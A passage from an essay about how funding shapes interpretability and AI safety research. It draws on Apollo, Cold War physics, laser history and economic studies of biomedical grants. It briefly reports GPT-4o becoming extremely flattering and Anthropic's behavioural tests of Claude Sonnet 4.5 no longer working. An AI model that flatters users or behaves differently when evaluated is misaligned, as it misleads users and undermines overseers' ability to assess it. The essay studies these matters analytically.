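He also discusses the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power always beat systems built around human knowledge. Potts denies that interpretability has to lead to hand-built systems. His example is how transformers represent word order. Researchers studied the limits of the original method and replaced it with one that handles much longer texts, which more computing power alone would not have achieved.

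Potts is least confident about interpretability's value for safety. In 2025 OpenAI found that its model GPT-4o had become extremely flattering. People noticed this from its behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis, and corrected the training and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. As far as the public knows, nobody used interpretability at any stage. Potts wrote that he still had no success story for interpretability in safety. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he wrote, he would spend heavily on people and AI systems that try to make it misbehave, and treat interpretability as a long-term investment for when such tests stop working. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, published soon after his essay, may be such a success story, because the behavioural tests had stopped working and a steering vector helped.

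His advice to the field includes more theory, more concrete improvements to models and less dependence on AI safety. This is sensible to someone who thinks interpretability is good science, but someone who fears faster AI would worry that such work speeds it up.

### Money and risk

Critics mainly complain that interpretability is useless and that it brings dangerous systems closer. These complaints are in tension, because the research could only have brought such systems much closer by making a counterfactual contribution to capabilities, in which case it is not as useless as some sceptics say. Both complaints can hold if, as plex argues, the research helps capabilities but does little for safety. That position needs evidence that the research helps capabilities, which so far consists mainly of a family of model designs and a few diffuse influences.

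Investors and funders pay for the value they expect, so they do not wait for evidence of it. Goodfire raised $200 million after *AxBench* had shown that most steering methods did much worse than prompting, though by then the company was also selling other uses of interpretability. A field can therefore grow on expected value without speeding up AI, at least for a while. RLHF, by contrast, was useful immediately, and it both attracted money and probably shortened the time before more powerful models arrived.

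Funding interpretability for its scientific uses brings its own risks, even though a better map of a genome does not make a chatbot more capable. A tool that explains what a DNA model has learned could help people create harmful designs as well as medicines. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data because they feared misuse.

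Potts ends his essay by consoling researchers with a list of fields that people once thought irrelevant. The first is theoretical physics, which he says seemed irrelevant until the atomic bomb.

Researchers can seldom know the balance in advance. In the discussion of plex's analogy, one commenter pointed out that less than half of the Apollo budget went on rockets, and that NASA often adapted military designs instead of supplying them. Another noted that spacesuits and life-support systems turned out to have almost no military use, while satellites became very important, and that neither outcome was clear at the time. Plex suggests asking "Who will cite my work?" instead of whether one can imagine good uses for it. The Hyena paper, for example, cites Anthropic's study of induction heads.

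## How scientists in other fields respond to funding

NASA's spending peaked in 1966 at about 4.4% of the US federal budget, as *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* correctly states. That figure covers all of NASA's work that year, including weather satellites and aircraft research as well as the Apollo moon-landing programme. Plex took it as a sign that the government was really paying for missile technology, much as AI companies might be paying for better products when they fund interpretability. The history of Apollo supports only part of this argument. Military funding of physics is a closer match, and economists have measured how biomedical scientists respond to grants.

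### Moon rockets and missiles

Apollo cost about $25 billion at the time. A little over a third of this went on the Saturn rockets and nearly as much on the spacecraft, which had few military uses. Missiles and moon rockets need similar boosters and guidance, but a warhead falls through the atmosphere at several kilometres a second and does not slow down to land. The lunar lander had to descend through a vacuum on its own engine and set two people down unharmed.

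Rocket designs mostly passed from missiles to spaceflight. Alan Shepard's first flight in 1961 used a modified Redstone, an Army missile. John Glenn orbited the Earth the following year on an Atlas, built to carry nuclear warheads, and the two-person Gemini flights used the Titan II missile. The F-1 engine, which powered the first stage of the Saturn V moon rocket, also began as an Air Force project. The Saturn V would have made a poor weapon because it took weeks to prepare on the launch pad. By the time it first flew, in 1967, the Air Force had hundreds of Minuteman missiles that could leave their silos within about a minute.

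The military did benefit indirectly from Apollo, though this link is weaker than the one plex's friend had in mind. A commenter on plex's post guessed that Apollo helped the contractors who also built missiles, by spreading their overheads and giving their staff more practice. The MIT laboratory that had designed the guidance system for the Navy's Polaris missile also designed Apollo's onboard computer. Apollo and the Minuteman II missile were both large early buyers of integrated circuits, which helped bring down the price.

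Prestige better explains the size of the budget. In April 1961, eight days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his vice-president to find a space programme with dramatic results that the United States could win. The following year he told James Webb, the head of NASA, "I'm not that interested in space", and said the point was to beat the Soviet Union. Plex's footnote on the space race mentions both its origins in the missile race and its symbolic importance.

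In the discussion of the post, plex still guessed that NASA would have had a much smaller budget without the overlap with national security. Another participant replied that the aim was to show neutral countries that the American system was superior. Kennedy's government saw neutral countries' opinion as a security matter, so the two motives are hard to separate. But we would expect funding for prestige to fall more readily after a success than funding for security. NASA's share of the federal budget started to fall before the first landing and was down to about 1% by the mid-1970s, and the government cancelled the last three planned landings, while missile programmes continued. If AI companies fund interpretability mainly for their reputation, their support could also fall once the public is impressed or has stopped paying attention.

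Apollo also offers little evidence that the scientists were fooling themselves. Wernher von Braun, who led the development of the Saturn V, had wanted to build spacecraft since his youth and had made missiles for Nazi Germany and then for the US Army. He knew what his sponsors wanted and used their money for his own purpose as well as theirs.

### Physics on military money

Physicists who did not build rockets also depended on military funding. According to Kaiser's (2020) lecture slides for *Physics in the 20th Century*, the military provided 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. The figures come from the historian Paul Forman and probably include money from the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that made nuclear weapons. Phelps and Pollard (1956) wrote at the time, in *Physics, physicists, and security*, that a large part of American physics research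 had been related to national security for fifteen years.

Forman argued in 1987 that military funding had changed the character of physics by drawing physicists towards devices and techniques the armed forces could use, and away from trying to understand nature for its own sake. The physicists felt free because the military rarely told them what to study, but in Forman's view they did not notice that their interests had moved towards those of their sponsors.

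Charles Townes worked in quantum electronics, the research that produced the laser. The armed forces paid for his laboratory at Columbia University, where he wanted to generate very short microwaves to study molecules. The Navy was interested in these microwaves for its own purposes and asked him to chair a committee on them. In 1951, before one of the committee's meetings, he thought of the maser, a device that uses molecules to amplify microwaves. Nobody had ordered him to invent it, but he had learned microwave techniques through wartime radar work, and his laboratory and committee both existed because the military wanted those techniques.

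The laser followed the maser and does the same with light. Physics Today's *How the military responded to the laser* quotes an observer who found that nearly every Army, Navy and Air Force agency was already supporting laser research or talking about it. Military programmes then made several types of laser much more powerful. According to Physics Today, most commercial uses were too risky for companies to fund, and military money made up a significant share of national support. Without it, there would probably have been less laser research of any kind for a while.

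Military funding affected students too. *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017), an Understanding Society blog post about a book by the historian Stuart Leslie, quotes his account of how military money built excellent engineering programmes at MIT, while the needs of the "national security state" set the pattern for how engineering was taught. Teachers pass on such patterns, which can therefore outlast the grants.

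Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, replied to Forman in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990). He agreed that defence-related agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but objected to the idea that their money had led physicists away from some truer physics, because physics is whatever physicists do. The agencies also paid for particle physics, most of which had no obvious military use, and physicists influenced the government in turn by advising it on weapons and technology.

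Forman and Kevles disagree partly about what to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without military money there would have been 100 physicists, 10 of them working on devices, and that with it there are 300, 120 of them working on devices. The share working on everything else has fallen from 90% to 60%, which looks like a diversion. But the number working on everything else has doubled from 90 to 180, so the rest of physics has also benefited. They could both accept these figures and still disagree, because calling the change a distortion requires a view about what physicists should have been doing.

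According to an essay in the online magazine Berfrois, historians were still trading barbs about this nearly 25 years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Critics of interpretability are in a better position than Forman because they can name their standard, which is reducing the risk of catastrophe. They may be wrong about which research reduces that risk, but that is at least an empirical question.

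### The price of changing topic

Historians can seldom say what a scientist would have done without the money they received. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated this for biomedical research, using targeted calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder in the field. Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves, but the agency also sets aside money for one-time calls on a particular disease, population or method, usually $2 million to $3 million each. Myers assembled data on how much money each call offered, which scientists applied, and how far the call was from each scientist's previous work, based on their publications.

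Such data can show how much extra funding scientists need before they will apply to work on a more distant topic. In a simplified example with invented numbers, one call offers $2 million for a topic close to most scientists' existing work, and 10% of them apply. Another call, on a somewhat more distant topic, has to offer $3 million to attract the same share. Scientists therefore need about $1 million more to make up for the extra distance. Real calls are not matched in pairs like this, so Myers fitted a statistical model to all of them together. The model also accounted for competition, since a larger sum attracts more applicants and so lowers each one's chance of winning.

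Myers found that scientists were very reluctant to change their research. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), an account of the study for the London School of Economics, he estimated that it takes roughly $4 million to make a scientist willing to change their research by 30%. Changes of that size are common in the data, but $4 million is more than any of the NIH's usual grants provides. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference, took four times the usual funds, or another $1 million a year.

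Scientists' decisions to apply for funding depended far more on how close their work was to the call's topic than on the amount of money offered, though larger sums attracted more applicants. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published paper, being among the 1% of scientists closest to the topic affected the decision to apply about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

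Myers also studied how winning affected scientists' later work. Better proposals tend to win, so simply comparing winners with losers would be misleading. He relied on the fact that one NIH panel scores proposals in the same area of science, but separate institutes fund them from their own budgets. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances because one went to an institute with more money left. Winners published more than comparable losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

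Targeted calls may therefore mostly find people who already work near a topic and let them do more of it. That is a weaker influence than getting people to change topics, but in the published paper Myers suggests that the calls may more than make up for their extra cost by attracting more productive scientists. He also wrote that he knew of no grant that pays scientists simply to change their laboratory's focus, even though the cost of changing may keep many of them on the wrong topic.

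Similarly, applicants to a Swedish research foundation's targeted calls moved towards the topics of the calls more than comparable researchers who had not applied. Some may have been moving that way already, which would also explain why they applied.

### Long grants and permission to fail

Funders can also change what scientists do by altering the terms of a grant. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammals. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, knowing he would lose his funding if it failed. The project worked, the NIH renewed his grant, and he shared the Nobel Prize in 2007.

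Few scientists would take that gamble. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) asked whether more would if their funder tolerated failure, and compared two ways of funding biomedical researchers in the United States.

| | Standard NIH grant | Howard Hughes Medical Institute |
|---|---|---|
| What the funder chooses | A project with set deliverables | A person, who may change projects |
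| Length | Usually three to five years | Usually five years, typically renewed at least once |
| After a poor start | Renewal is unlikely | The first review is lenient, and anyone the institute drops gets two more years of money |
| Feedback | Critiques of varying quality, and little between reviews | Detailed, from leading scientists, with annual meetings |

The study followed 73 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. Because they were already outstanding scientists, the economists needed an outstanding comparison group. They used 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes and estimated each one's chance, p, of a Hughes appointment from their earlier papers, grants and personal characteristics. In one version, each prize winner was weighted by p/(1 − p), so someone with a one-in-three chance counted half as much as a Hughes investigator, and someone with a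 one-in-eleven chance counted a tenth as much. The group's average then depends mostly on people who could easily have been appointed. The main estimates also compared changes in each person's output over time, which removes the effect of any constant differences in talent.

Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers among the 1% most cited in their year. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than their own least successful earlier work. If the programme had merely picked brilliant people, it should not have increased such failures. Their papers also used newer keywords and overlapped less with their own earlier topics.

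Azoulay and colleagues could not assign appointments at random, so the institute's judges may have picked people who were already about to try something new. Hughes investigators also had more money, and they published no more per dollar than NIH grantees. The economists did not see their result as a criticism of the NIH, since nobody knows whether the programme would work for less exceptional scientists or what it would cost to expand.

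The programme also took years to have an effect. The two groups' output was similar for about three years after the appointments, and the Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder who judged the programme after three years would have concluded that it made no difference.

A later survey, Myers and Tham's *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), asked a nationally representative sample of academic researchers how a hypothetical grant with randomly varied terms would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made respondents more willing to take risks, but only if they already had tenure. A researcher without tenure could still be unemployed in the sixth year after starting a five-year grant. Because the grants were hypothetical, respondents may have overestimated how bold they would be with real money.

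### Why safe topics pay

Even a scientist with secure funding has reasons to stay on familiar ground. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013; published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015) uses about 6.5 million abstracts of biomedical papers to map which chemicals scientists had studied together. It records a link each time two chemicals appear in the same paper. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in new papers repeated known ones, and only 1.8% involved a chemical new to the map.

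These proportions hardly changed, although the number of possible new links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones. Scientists were therefore pursuing a shrinking share of the possible links. Most of those links were surely worthless, but Foster and colleagues doubted that this could explain the whole pattern.

They then compared citations across different kinds of project. The last column of the table is calculated from their averages, assuming that a project on known links succeeds 80% of the time.

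| Project | Average citations if published | Success rate needed to be equally worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Known links only | 8.38 | 80% |
| At least one new link between known chemicals | 11.00 | 61% |
| At least one new chemical | 12.90 | 52% |

A safe project earns 0.8 × 8.38, or about 6.7, citations on average. A project on a new chemical earns more citations when it works, but it must work more than half the time to match that average. Foster and colleagues thought risky projects were unlikely to succeed that often, which would make the safe choice better for anyone who only wants citations. Some scientists take the risk anyway, probably because they hope for a great success. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had published new links and new chemicals more often than other scientists.

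The main weakness of the study is that failed projects leave no papers, so nobody could observe the real success rates. Two chemicals can also appear in the same abstract even if nobody has studied how they are related. But the argument about rewards does not depend much on the exact percentages. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) reports Evans's suggestion that institutions could reward whole groups, as Bell Labs did. They could also fund individuals regardless of project, as the Hughes institute already does, so that researchers can combine safe work with risky work.

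### Credit for being first

Not every researcher needs to take risks, as long as enough people try each promising approach. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that ambition can help spread researchers across approaches. If everyone chose the approach most likely to be right, nobody would try the others. Researchers who want credit have a reason to choose a less popular approach, because each person working on a popular one is less likely to make the discovery.

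Suppose that four researchers want to solve a problem and that only one of two approaches, A or B, can work. A is more promising. With one, two, three or four people on it, the chance that it gives the solution is 36%, 50%, 57% or 60%. For B with one or two people the chance is 18% or 24%. Whoever solves the problem first gets all the credit, and people on the same approach are equally likely to be first. (All the numbers are invented.)

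| People on A and B | Chance that somebody solves it | Each A researcher's chance of credit | Each B researcher's chance of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 60% | 15% | |
| 3 and 1 | 75% | 19% | 18% |
| 2 and 2 | 74% | 25% | 12% |

If all four start on A, one of them can raise her chance of credit from 15% to 18% by switching to B. After that, nobody gains by moving. A second researcher who left A would see her chance fall from 19% to 12%, and the one on B would drop to 15% by going back. Their selfish choices lead to the best available division of researchers between the two approaches. If all four had backed the likelier approach, they would have solved the problem only 60% of the time.

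A small change in the odds can undo this result. If one person on B had a 14% chance instead of 18%, nobody would leave A, because staying gives each person 15%. Yet moving one person would still raise the community's chance from 60% to 71%. The fourth person on A raises its chance by only three percentage points, but she gets an equal share of the credit, most of which would otherwise go to her colleagues. Crowding can therefore persist even when everybody is well informed and the rewards are fair.

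Unequal rewards make the problem worse. If journals and employers value a success with A one and a half times as much as a success with B, and the other numbers are the original ones, staying on A is worth 22.5%, compared with 18% for B. All four scientists then stay on A, and the community's chance is 60% again. A funder could correct this by paying more for B.

In a 2003 paper, Michael Strevens, another philosopher, defended the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. Rewarding only the first discoverer pushes people towards the approaches with the best prospects more strongly than also rewarding the runners-up would. Strevens argued that society should want this, because a second discovery of the same thing is usually worth little to it. Both philosophers assume that researchers have a good idea of each approach's chances, which is least likely in a new field.

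Racing can also lower the quality of research. In structural biology, which works out the shapes of large molecules, the most promising projects attract the most competitors, and scientists finish them faster but produce lower-quality structures. The effect is smaller among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing. Myers and Tham found that both longer and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed, which suggests many race for money.

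### A bandwagon in cancer research

Researchers sometimes converge on the same idea. In the late 1970s and 1980s, large numbers of cancer researchers took up the theory that cancer arises when certain normal genes change into forms called oncogenes. The sociologist Joan Fujimura, who studied this case, called it a bandwagon, meaning that many people, laboratories and organisations had committed their resources to one approach.

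Her 1988 explanation was that researchers were offered a theory and a set of tools together. Methods for cutting, copying and comparing DNA had become standard enough for newcomers to learn fairly quickly, and companies sold many of the materials. The theory was broad enough for people who worked on viruses, inherited disease or cell growth to restate their own problems in its terms. Graduate students could find projects they could finish in the usual time, and established scientists could add the new tools to their laboratories without giving up what they knew. Myers's figures suggest that scientists are willing to take small steps of this kind.

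Each group that joined gave the next more reason to follow. The National Cancer Institute funded work on the theory, universities hired people who could do it, and companies saw a market for tools and treatments. By then a young researcher could take up the theory for its good problems, jobs and colleagues, without believing it was the best explanation of cancer.

The rush into oncogene research led to useful drugs. By the early 2000s, doctors were using trastuzumab for some breast cancers and imatinib for a type of leukaemia, both of which target the products of particular oncogenes. But the success of these drugs does not show that the field had divided its effort well. Treatments that help the immune system attack tumours were less fashionable to study for decades, yet became some of the most important cancer treatments in the 2010s. They might have arrived sooner if more people had worked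 on them earlier.

Sparse autoencoders spread in much the same way, since free collections such as Gemma Scope helped students as ready-made DNA materials had helped cancer biologists. But sparse autoencoders fared less well. The community moved from enthusiasm to doubt in about a year and a half, which is short by the standards of cancer research.

### What carries over to interpretability

Myers's estimates probably overstate how hard it is to get interpretability researchers to change topic. A biomedical scientist who switches may need new animals, equipment and staff, and may have spent fifteen years becoming an expert. Many interpretability researchers have spent only a year or two in the field and need little more than a computer to switch. MATS scholars are still choosing a specialty, and a grant far smaller than $4 million could plausibly change one scholar's choice.

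Established researchers are more like the scientists Myers studied. Language researchers who adopted the word "mechanistic" mostly kept their methods, as one would expect if changing vocabulary is much easier than changing expertise. Moving between experimental work and the mathematical theory of agency, in either direction, would be a larger step still.

The NIH's targeted calls also compete with its ordinary grants. A scientist who dislikes every targeted topic can propose something else and have a reasonable chance of funding, so it takes a lot of money to get her to change topics. AI safety researchers depend far more on a single foundation, so even a modest call such as Open Philanthropy's in 2025 may influence their choice of topics more than a similar sum would in biomedicine.

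The evidence for long and tolerant grants is harder to apply to AI safety. The Hughes investigators had usually reached the point of getting tenure, and in Myers and Tham's survey only people with tenure said that longer grants would make them bolder. Most newcomers to AI safety have no comparable security. A recent graduate given five years of freedom might still choose papers to impress her next employer, unless the grant came with a job.

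Timing is an even greater difficulty. The Hughes programme began to show results after four or five years, and some safety researchers think there is a serious chance that very powerful AI will arrive sooner than that. For them, a long-term grant may produce results too late, so they have a reason unrelated to careers to prefer quick projects. A funder who expects powerful AI to take longer should favour long-term grants. They could agree on everything in the economic literature and still support different work because they expect different timelines.

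Quick, cheap experiments reduce the penalty for failure that Foster and colleagues describe. Someone who loses a week on a bad idea can try another, whereas a failed mouse experiment can take up a year of a doctorate. This could lead interpretability researchers to take more risks than chemists. But it also makes it easy for many people to try the same thing at once, and rivals can finish within days of one another, which gives researchers good reason to rush.

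None of these studies covers a field in which employers own what scientists study. The US military could keep a device secret, but it could not stop scientists elsewhere from studying microwaves. Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov worked out the principle of the maser in Moscow while Townes was building one in New York, and the three shared a Nobel prize. A cancer biologist whom the NIH turns down can study the same gene with other funding. An outsider who wants to examine the activations of Claude or GPT-6 Astra needs permission from the company that owns the model, even if she is well funded.

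Companies can therefore influence which topics researchers study through what they let them examine, without paying anyone to change. Studies of grants would miss this influence because no one applies for anything or gets turned down. Researchers who leave a company lose access to its models immediately but keep their skills and interests, so comparing their work before and after they leave is one way to measure the effect. If they soon take up different questions, access was guiding their choices more than they may have realised.
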